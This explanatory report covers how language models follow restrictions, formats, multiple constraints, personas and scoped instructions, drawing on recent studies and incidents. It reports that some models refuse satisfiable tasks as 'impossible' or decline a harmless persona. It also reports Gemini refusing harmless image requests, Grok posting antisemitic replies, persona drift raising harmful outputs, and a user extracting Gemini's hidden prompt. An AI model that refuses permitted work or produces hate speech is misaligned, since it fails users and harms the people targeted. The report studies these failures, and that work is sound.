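A judge that scores each answer on its own can miss much of the quality lost to a restriction, so a developer who tests a comma ban this way might conclude that it is harmless. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the average measured loss across the eight restrictions was 3.5% when it scored answers singly and 23% when it compared them in pairs. For the ban on lists, the measured loss was zero with single scoring and 13% with paired comparison. A short answer can be accurate and clear, so a judge that sees it alone has no sign that anything is missing.

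The two methods differed in their instructions as well as in the number of answers shown. The single-answer judge also rated clarity, which a ban may not harm, while the paired-comparison judge was told to be discriminating and use the full scale. Some of the gap may come from this wording. Even so, anyone testing a restriction should compare the answers with unrestricted ones and ask the same questions about both. If certain facts matter, it is safer to list them and count how many remain in the restricted answers.

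Such tests are also worth running on everyday instructions. Asking for a strictly professional tone made Llama's answers 13% less comprehensive and Qwen2.5's 20% less comprehensive. Asking the models to hedge claims with words like "may" made both models' answers about 26% less comprehensive.

### The cost of a required format

Software often needs a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which divides the answer into named fields that a program can read. A developer can request the format in the prompt, and can also enforce it by blocking, at each step, every token that would break it. The blocking depends only on the format, so the remaining tokens may not lead to a good answer.

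*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on problems in mathematics, science and logic, with and without a required format. In the six open-weight models, requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for the format. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59 points, because the model filled in placeholders instead of working out the answers.

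Other tests of enforcement give conflicting results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON lowered three models' scores on school mathematics slightly or not at all, while enforcing it lowered them by between 1.2 points (Qwen3-8B) and 25.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B). According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), enforcement improves results when the prompt asks for exactly the format that the software enforces, though reasoning inside JSON can still be worse than reasoning freely. A mismatch between the prompt and the enforced format may explain some of the losses in other tests.

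The difficulty of the problem also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested a long JSON template on hard competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without the template, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53%, largely because its answers ran into the length limit. Haiku scored 81% when asked for the same content in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with enough room to finish. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96% to 91% on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The difference was only seven problems out of 133, which is weak evidence that the template harms performance at that level.

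Rewriting helps here, as it did with the comma ban. When the models reasoned freely first and then converted the result to JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of the lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini 87%. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, answering first and formatting second significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. This two-step method uses roughly twice as many tokens. Requirements other than a data format can also reduce accuracy. *SciMIF* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was generally less accurate on science questions when the prompt added requirements for the output.

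### Many constraints at once

Prompts in real products often contain several instructions that must all hold. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter. Programs checked every answer and screened out combinations known to be impossible. With k constraints in the prompt, the average success rate on each was about

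72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

This gives 41% for eight constraints, but the models met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the probabilities multiply. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time would meet eight independent ones only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Some failures occur together, since a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on it.

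| Model | Success with one constraint | Success on each of eight | Number of constraints at which meeting all of them falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 80% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 66% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 30% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78% | 25% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 43% | 2 |

Except for Llama 3.1 405B, these models are much more recent than those in the comma study, although newer ones have since appeared. The ranking depends partly on the test's settings. Claude 4.7 Opus had four times the token limit of the others, which raised it from tenth place to second. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked off its final answer as instructed only 47% of the time, so the programs often checked its reasoning as well.

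The limit also depends on the type of constraint. Models nearly always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only requirement, but did so just 40% of the time across all the prompts. Their success rate at avoiding a forbidden word fell much less, from 98% to 90%, perhaps because an essay leaves plenty of room to rephrase.

Asking three of the models to plan first did not reliably help. Having a model check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints. Taking the best of five helped less than half as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because models tended to fail on the same prompts each time.

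*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in conversations where users added format requirements along the way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every requirement in 48% of tasks, although a strong model had solved each task at least once when the researchers built the test. Most models' success rate with three requirements was only about a third of their rate with one. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones, so forgetting does not seem to be the cause. Reasoning raised one Qwen3.5 model's score from 22% to 38%. Dividing the constraints among the sections of a document may also help the strongest models, since *LIFT* (2026) found that constraints elsewhere in a document affected those models only mildly.

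Models also differ in how they fail. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro declined the task in about half of their failures on prompts that could be satisfied, often calling the combination of rules impossible. GPT-5.5 declined in 17% of its failures, and the Llama models and Grok 4.1 in fewer than 1%, so they nearly always gave an answer that broke a rule. A refusal is easy to notice, but a broken rule may go unseen unless software checks for it. That check will still pass an answer that obeys a ban on commas by leaving out half its content.

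## Asking for an unlikely character or viewpoint

A system instruction can assign the model a character, or persona, such as a retired nurse who distrusts hospitals. Game designers use personas to write dialogue, and researchers use them to simulate students and survey respondents. The model has to work out what such a person would say, including on subjects the description leaves out.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's ability to play characters to the first stage of training. A base model learns to continue text by all sorts of people, so it learns what different characters tend to say. Further training then makes one character, a helpful AI assistant, the default. A persona in the system instruction makes what that character would say more probable, but the model's prior still includes the assistant.

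Each trait in a description makes other traits more or less likely. In US surveys, liberals are more likely than conservatives to favor a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, so a liberal who favors one is a congruous persona. A liberal who supports increased military spending is an incongruous persona, because the first trait makes the second less likely. Such people write relatively little of the text a model learns from, so the word "liberal" makes the model less likely to express the opinion the user wants.

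### Measuring the effect of an unusual combination

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) were the first to measure this effect, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*. They took 60 opinions on politics, race and gender from Pew Research Center surveys and created personas by pairing each opinion once with a group that tends to hold it and once with a group that tends not to. They then asked seven models for statements that each persona would agree with and others would not, and collected 50 statements per persona from each model.

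GPT-4 read every statement next to the assigned opinion and its opposite, and chose which of the two the statement supported. Its choices closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. A model's steerability is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion. The averages for the seven models were:

| Subject | Opinion with no group named | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
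|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Models were on average 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward incongruous personas than toward congruous ones. Naming a group that fits the opinion made almost no difference, while naming one that doesn't fit made the models express the opinion less often. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralize from the view most people in a group hold, so that the group's name leads them to express that view even when the prompt assigns the opposite one. The models' own leanings are a poor explanation, because their answers to the original survey questions hardly predicted which opinions they would express well in character.

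GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model, scoring at least 98% on everything except incongruous political personas, where it scored 83.5%. However, its statements were very similar to each other. Liu and colleagues measured variety by converting each statement to a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distance between pairs. GPT-3.5 scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the largest Llama 2 chat model and 0.54 for a version of Llama 2 trained only on example answers. A model can therefore score highly on steerability by repeatedly restating the assigned opinion, which would be of little use for simulating a group of people.

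All seven models date from 2023. Larger and newer models are better at following instructions to give an unlikely answer, so the gap may well be smaller now.

### Is the model right to doubt such a person?

These results might reflect accurate prediction rather than a fault. Most liberals do not want higher military spending, so a model that predicts a liberal will oppose it is usually right.

If one liberal in ten supports higher military spending, a prompt that specifies only a liberal should produce that view about a tenth of the time. Once the prompt also states the view, conditioning excludes the liberals who don't hold it, so the rarity of the combination no longer matters.

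The rarity would still matter if the description could be wrong. If 2% of descriptions gave the opposite of the person's real opinion, Bayes' rule would put the probability that this liberal really supports higher spending at

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 84%

These numbers are invented, but they show that a small allowance for mistakes could produce a shortfall as large as GPT-3.5's. Such an allowance makes sense for a report about a real person, but not for an assigned character, because the user decides what the character believes.

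People with unusual combinations of views are quite common. In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. This can be true even if each belief is rare. If the ten were independent, only 6% of people would need to hold each one. A simulated population without these people would look more divided than the real one.

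The objection is much stronger for traits the description does not mention. If a simulation requires guessing an unstated opinion, the group's most common answer is the best single guess, even though it will be wrong for every member who would answer differently.

### Guessing an opinion that the description leaves out

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to improve these guesses. They call a person's answer incongruous if people with the same background rarely give it. One example is a climate activist who worries about the electricity grid and so opposes phasing out coal. By their count, 61% of the answers in their survey data were incongruous. The figure is this high partly because they counted every answer other than the group's most common one, and when a question has several options, most people may well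 choose one of the others.

Their method trains additional components around an existing language model:

1. A separate program condenses the person's background and the question into a single vector. A small network turns this vector into 32 artificial tokens, which the language model receives along with the ordinary text.
2. The system works through a series of survey questions that the person has answered. After each one, training moves an internal summary of the person toward the real answer and away from the other options. It then adjusts the artificial tokens to make the model more likely to write that answer.
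3. Training freezes these components and adds small adjustable matrices to the language model, which adapt it to a task such as answering multiple-choice questions.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on people whose answers they had not used in training. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruous answers, plain prompt | 28.6% | 29.3% | 28.5% |
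| Congruous answers, full method | 35.4% | 39.8% | 40.6% |
| Incongruous answers, plain prompt | 28.4% | 27.8% | 26.8% |
| Incongruous answers, full method | 33.9% | 36.5% | 38.2% |

The method helped with both kinds of answer, but slightly more with congruous ones, so the gap between them grew. With plain prompts, the models did equally badly on both kinds, which casts doubt on the idea that they were falling back on stereotypes. A model that always gave the group's typical answer would get nearly all the congruous cases right and nearly all the incongruous ones wrong.

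Some of the gain may not come from understanding people better. With a plain prompt, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics, while the full method raised Mistral's score to 47.2%. These scores could arise if a model gave nearly everyone the same answer and then switched to a more popular one. Chu and colleagues also report an overall politics score of 48.4% for Llama, which is inconsistent with its scores of 17.9% on congruous answers and 12.3% on incongruous ones. But on the other six subjects, Llama averaged 39% with the full method and 31% with only the added matrices, so the extra steps seem to help.

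### Whether a persona's effect carries over

A developer who finds that a persona works may want to reuse it with another model or in a longer prompt. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 traits in seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after further training. They compared prompts that differed in only one trait, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and measured how much the difference changed the log odds of one answer over another.

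Further training affected some traits more than others. In OLMo 3, it strengthened the trait's effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of trait and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. Zhou and colleagues described these changes with a separate multiplier for each combination, fitted on 181 questions. On 45 new questions, these multipliers predicted the models' answers slightly better than a single multiplier for all traits did in six of the seven models, but the improvement was statistically significant in only two.

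The multipliers were much less useful for other models or reworded prompts. When Zhou and colleagues applied one model's multipliers to another, adjusting only their overall strength, they predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. After the prompt was reworded, newly fitted multipliers predicted better than the old ones in all six models tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often worsened the predictions less. A developer should therefore measure a persona's effect again after changing the model or rewording the prompt.

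A trait can also lose nearly all its effect in a detailed description. In base models, a trait inside a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. If a trait alone raised the probability of an answer from 50% to 73% (a change of 1 in the log odds), 5% of that effect would raise it to only 51%. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the other traits or the length of the prompt caused the loss. They measured ordinary traits, but an unusual trait in the middle of a long biography may also have little influence on the answers.

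A model can react strongly to a persona without reacting realistically. In a separate comparison with US surveys, models got the direction of differences between groups of people right only 57% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

### Villains

Some characters are improbable because further training discourages the behavior they require. A villain has to lie, but developers train assistants to be honest.

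In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and described the character and the scene. Language models graded the performances. Each score started at 5, lost points for every lapse in character and gained a little for length. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who were selfish but not truly malicious.

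The models lost the most points on villains who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, the manipulative queen Maeve tries to get into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while Z.ai's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of calculated smiles and subtle provocations. GLM-4.6 also had the highest average score for villains, 2.96. Reasoning did not improve villain scores. Across seven models that can work with or without it, the average was 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

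Yi and colleagues blame safety training and point out that the Claude models ranked between 10th and 16th for villains, despite being among the best in general conversation. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked even lower, and the test didn't compare the same model with and without safety training. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) tested the effect of training more directly by varying the share of villain dialogue, from zero to 50%, in the data used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As the share rose, safety scores fell but role-play scores improved, so training can make villains easier to play.

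A model may also refuse a role altogether. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping vulnerable groups.

### People who know less than the model

A model that knows the right answers is unlikely to produce a ten-year-old's mistakes, even though an ordinary ten-year-old is not an unusual character. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 on a reading test. They prompted the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might not always be right. The pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly. The six models answered between 96% and 98.5% correctly, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest, had the highest score. Asking for a below-average student was unreliable, because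 one of the two models tested this way mostly ignored the request.

Limiting what the model could see worked much better. Balog and Bakken had the model read the text and write down at most four facts, then removed the text and asked the questions. The gap between the pupils' average score and the model's fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 29.8 to 9.1 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The simulated pupils still tended to get different questions wrong than real pupils did. Question difficulty had a correlation of only 0.30 between real pupils and Flash-Lite, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

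Even when a model denies knowing something, the knowledge can affect its answers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families that their character had never heard of a particular product, substance or organization. They paired each real name with a similar-looking invented one. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a fiber supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They asked two of the models whether the character knew the real item, and neither answered yes in 96 questions. Yet the five models rated real items with a good reputation 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale.

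For items with a bad reputation, the average difference was close to zero, but it combined opposite effects. The models rated real household chemicals 0.57 points below their invented partners when the question concerned a known hazard, and rated real brands 0.63 points above theirs. Knowledge of the facts may have lowered the ratings for chemicals, and familiarity alone may have raised those for brands. How the names sound could also explain some of the difference, since Lee and colleagues had no ratings from people who knew neither name.

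Base models also struggle to set aside what a character should not know, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), so further training is not the only cause of this problem. Base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them. Adding detail to the prompt may not help. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models that played novices were more coherent, wordy and focused on the solution than real learners, and richer context made them more so.

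### The default character and drift away from it

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model is from its default assistant character. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role and compared them with its activations as the default assistant. The direction from the average role to the assistant, which they call the Assistant Axis, closely matched the main way in which the roles differed. Consultants and evaluators were near the assistant, while ghosts and bards were at the far end.

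Prompting alone often gets a model to adopt a role only in part. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues also used a steering vector to move its activations away from the assistant persona, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under the same kind of steering, Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, and Gemma mostly invented nonhuman ones. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. The roles in this test were close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, so the mysticism did not come from the prompt.

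Models can also drift from the default character without a steering vector or an assigned role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant when discussing coding or writing, but drifted away when a user discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness. The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from its previous answer. This suggests the model responds mainly to the current message, so a return to a practical task may bring it back to the default character.

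Drift can make harmful answers more likely. Lu and colleagues assigned models a role, asked an unrelated question and then made a harmful request. The farther the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

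## Keeping an instruction to the cases it was meant for

A system instruction reaches the model in every conversation, but its author usually has only some conversations in mind. A company that tells its chatbot to answer programming questions with code alone does not want bare code in reply to a question about history. The scope of an instruction is the set of inputs for which its author wants it to change the output. On any other input, the model should behave as if the instruction were absent, so the KL divergence between its output distributions with and without the instruction should be zero. A model can overgeneralize an instruction to unintended cases, just as it can infer unstated traits from a persona.

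### Testing inside, near and far from the scope

A scope test compares a model's answers with and without the instruction on three groups of inputs. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, give examples for an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet:

| Group | Example | Desired effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Code with no explanation |
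| Near the scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | None |
| Far from the scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | None |

Near-scope prompts share words or subject matter with the instruction, so they are easy to mistake for cases it covers. Tests of personalized chatbots divide prompts in a similar way. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes some questions unrelated to anything stored about the user and others with misleading signals. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a far-scope test by comparing accuracy with and without a user profile on questions from standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, where the right answer cannot depend on who is asking.

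The results should include both how well the model follows the instruction within its intended scope and how much its behavior changes outside that scope. Measured only within the scope, a model that applies the instruction everywhere would get a perfect score, as would a model that ignores the instruction if measured only outside it.

### Learning feedback too well

Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback, each meant for only some situations, on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They compared each new answer with the model's original answer to the same prompt. They used simple rules to score 14 pieces of feedback, such as a change of length, and GPT-4 to score the rest. A score of 1 meant that the new answer followed the feedback much better than the original, and −1 meant the reverse. They averaged these scores for prompts where the feedback was meant to apply. For other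 prompts, they averaged the absolute values so that changes in opposite directions would not cancel.

| Method | Compliance inside the scope | Behavior change outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on answers revised to follow the feedback | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same fine-tuning, plus original answers to prompts outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
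| Training to prefer revised answers to original ones, inside the scope only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO, the method proposed in *RLVF* | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt had the strongest effect where the feedback applied, but it also changed answers a great deal elsewhere, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback only when it applied. Among the older methods, those that taught the model a piece of feedback well also tended to make it use that feedback in other cases. The simpler remedies reduced this spread but also greatly reduced compliance where the feedback applied. For example, asking the model to reason first about whether the feedback applied halved the change in cases where it didn't, but cut compliance by two fifths in cases where it did.

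C3PO trains the model separately for each piece of feedback:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback could matter. In each category it writes some prompts inside the scope and some that only look related. An existing dataset supplies unrelated prompts.
2. The model answers all these prompts without the feedback, then revises its in-scope answers to follow it.
3. Training makes the revised answers more likely than the originals inside the scope. On all the other prompts, it teaches the model to keep giving its original answers.

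This kept most of the compliance that prompting achieved, with less than a third of the change outside the instruction's scope. The test somewhat favored C3PO, because the same generator produced the near-scope prompts for training and testing. The scores outside the scope also include chance variation between two answers, so even an unaffected model might not score zero. A stricter version of step 3 held the model's whole probability distribution close to the original outside the scope, but this substantially reduced compliance inside the scope.

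Without a safeguard like step 3, training for one situation can leak into others. OpenAI described a case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). A reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favor metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other answers. A leak that starts from such a low rate outside Nerdy answers can grow a lot before a small far-scope test detects it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

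### Stored preferences in the wrong letter

Many chat products save a user's preferences and add them to later prompts. A preference for jokes and emojis suits casual conversation but not a letter asking a court clerk for more time. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference fits. They created ten users, each with five preferences and a long list of personal facts, and had models write 39 kinds of formal message for each user. Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences suited which message, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

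The failures are easy to recognize, such as a message to an insurance agent that began "It's Rambo here!" and a loan application that addressed the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". In a second version of the test, Yoon and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable, with the two sentences | Unsuitable, with the two sentences |
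|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 85% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 85% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 85% | 13% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together instead of selecting among them. That fits Mistral 7B, which applied the fewest unsuitable preferences (38%) but also only half of the suitable ones. It does not fit these four models well, because they applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate while their rates for unsuitable ones ranged from 41% to 86%. Adding two sentences to the prompt moved Gemini 3 Pro from worst to best of the four, so it could evidently distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences in most cases. The original prompt included the instruction that stored memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed"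 and mentioned no exceptions, so much of Gemini's failure seems to come from following the prompt as written.

Reasoning helped only when the prompt stated the scope. A reasoning version of Qwen3 applied more unsuitable preferences than the ordinary version under the original prompt, but fewer once the prompt included the two sentences. One of its reasoning traces shows how reasoning can lead a model to apply unsuitable preferences. The model listed the user's preferences, including sarcasm, as requirements and ticked them off.

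Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for where the judgment goes wrong. When they asked Gemma 4 31B only to label each preference as applicable or not, it rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones in the *BenchPreS* tasks. But when it wrote the message, a judge rated how strongly those same preferences showed at 9.4 out of 10.

They then asked models to label the preferences first and write the message second, and measured the log odds of the label "apply" before the model had written any of the message. Asking for the message raised those log odds by an average of 0.3 to 5.2, depending on the model and the tasks. For Qwen3.5 27B on the *BenchPreS* tasks, the increase was 1.26, which multiplies the odds by 3.5 and would raise a 20% chance of applying a preference to 47%. When the second step was only to write "Task completed.", the odds either fell or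 barely changed. The request for a message made the models more inclined to apply all preferences, but they still ranked suitable ones above unsuitable ones about as well as before.

This suggests making the decision in a separate call and putting the resulting labels in the writing prompt. For Gemma, that lowered the score for unsuitable preferences from 9.4 to 1.1 and left the score for suitable ones at 8.2. It worked less well on a second set of tasks, where the unwanted preferences were irrelevant rather than improper and the scores of the four models tested stayed between 4.5 and 6.2.

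### Rules with an explicit condition

Even a small model can usually follow an instruction's condition if it is stated and easy to check. In *Test, then Route* (2026), a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters was right 96% of the time on rules such as flagging an order above a limit and approving it otherwise.

Models have more trouble with inputs that closely resemble the cases an instruction covers. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) added rules to a task in which models sort medical notes by urgency. One rule required the model to mark a note as urgent if it contained the code word "saffron", whatever the symptoms. On near-miss inputs, a 27-billion-parameter model was right only 76% to 78% of the time. It scored 91% to 100% on decoy code words and near-synonyms, but only 28% to 31% on longer words that contained the code word, such as "velvetwood"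 when the code word was "velvet". The rule's wording may explain some of these errors, since "velvetwood" arguably does mention "velvet". A developer who wants a rule to apply only to whole words should state that in the rule.

Models do much better with exceptions that professions have written down. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Some scenarios covered recognized exceptions, such as a doctor's right to withhold information that would seriously harm the patient. The models' recommended actions earned 95.9% of the possible credit against professional standards, although the graders were three of the 12 models tested. Training data probably includes a good deal about medical confidentiality, but models have no information about the exceptions a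 company intends for its own chatbot unless the company writes them down.

A separate part of *ContextAdapt* varied the stakes of a scenario while keeping it on the same side of the professional rule. Scores for low and high stakes differed by 10.3 percentage points on average, so the boundary can shift with details that should not matter.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", including requests set in a particular historical context. The model had also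 become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, which suggests that a second restriction was also applied to cases it wasn't meant for.

Google's account of the historical pictures points clearly to an instruction that wasn't limited to the cases it was meant for. The improbability of the images does not explain the error. A racially diverse group of American founding fathers is presumably rare in any training set, and a model that reverted to its prior would have drawn white men. The prior was right in this case, but the steering overrode it.

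It is less clear which part of the system lacked the exception, because Raghavan does not say whether "tuned" means retraining the model or changing its prompts. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the AI expert Peter Gostev got Gemini to reveal the prompt it had sent to the image model, and that prompt contained added mentions of different ethnicities. A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the image model drew what the altered prompt described, and the fault lay in the step that altered it.

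OpenAI used a similar technique with its DALL·E image generator in 2022, and said it applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender. That condition would protect a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", one of Raghavan's examples, but not necessarily a request for the founding fathers, which implies a race without naming it. A near-scope test therefore needs cases where the exception is implied, which a list of forbidden overrides based on explicit words would miss.

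### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On the night of July 7, 2025, an update restored old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the instructions and published its new system prompt.

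xAI says it found the cause through ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and observing what changes. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, names three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI says that the lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

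The line about tone doesn't limit which posts it applies to, so a model that matches the tone of a hateful post is following the instruction faithfully. xAI presumably never wanted that. Training a model to follow instructions more closely would make this kind of failure worse.

The line about bluntness is harder to interpret, because being blunt doesn't require praising Hitler. Engadget also reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which is hard to explain as tone matching. Grok may have inferred a broader character from the description, as models do with personas, but xAI has not published evidence for or against this. It also has not released figures from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed or whether all three were needed.

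We can learn little from this evidence about how improbable the extremist replies were. They must have been rare under Grok's usual prompt, but nobody outside xAI knows how rare, and an extremist thread in the input would make them more likely. In *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, The Decoder is skeptical of the company's decision to blame the prompt rather than the underlying model, and notes that xAI discloses little about how it trains Grok. If xAI reported the ablations correctly, the lines were necessary for the behavior, but they might not have had the same effect on a differently trained model.

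Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok may simply have been following its instructions when it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed the prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok said its prompt demanded this view "even if the query is unrelated", but warns that Grok is not a reliable source about itself. If the quotation is genuine, the instruction explicitly covered every conversation, and a scope test would have found no discrepancy between it and Grok's behavior. The relevant remedy is to review who can change the prompt, as xAI promised to do.

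### Writing and testing the boundary

The easiest measure is to state the instruction's scope and known exceptions in the instruction itself. After the July incident, xAI's new prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, but only if they were "well substantiated with empirical evidence". Explaining the reason for an instruction can also help. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends replacing a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. The guide also warns that emphatic wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" can make some newer models use the tool too often, and that "If in doubt" has a similar effect.

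An instruction can also be too narrow. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts literally and does not extend an instruction from one item to another, so a developer who wants a format in every section has to ask for it in every section. OpenAI describes its own model similarly in *GPT-5.5*. Neither developer gives measurements, but their descriptions are a good reason to repeat the scope test after changing models. A newer model may apply an instruction too broadly if it is still written in the capital letters that an older model needed.

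Most testing should focus on prompts near the edge of an instruction's scope. The results should be weighted by how often each kind of request occurs, because even a low error rate produces many mistakes when most requests fall outside the scope. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 requests fall within the scope, and the model correctly applies the instruction to 90% of them, or 45. If it also applies the instruction to 5% of the other 950, it makes about 48 mistakes, more than the number of correct applications.

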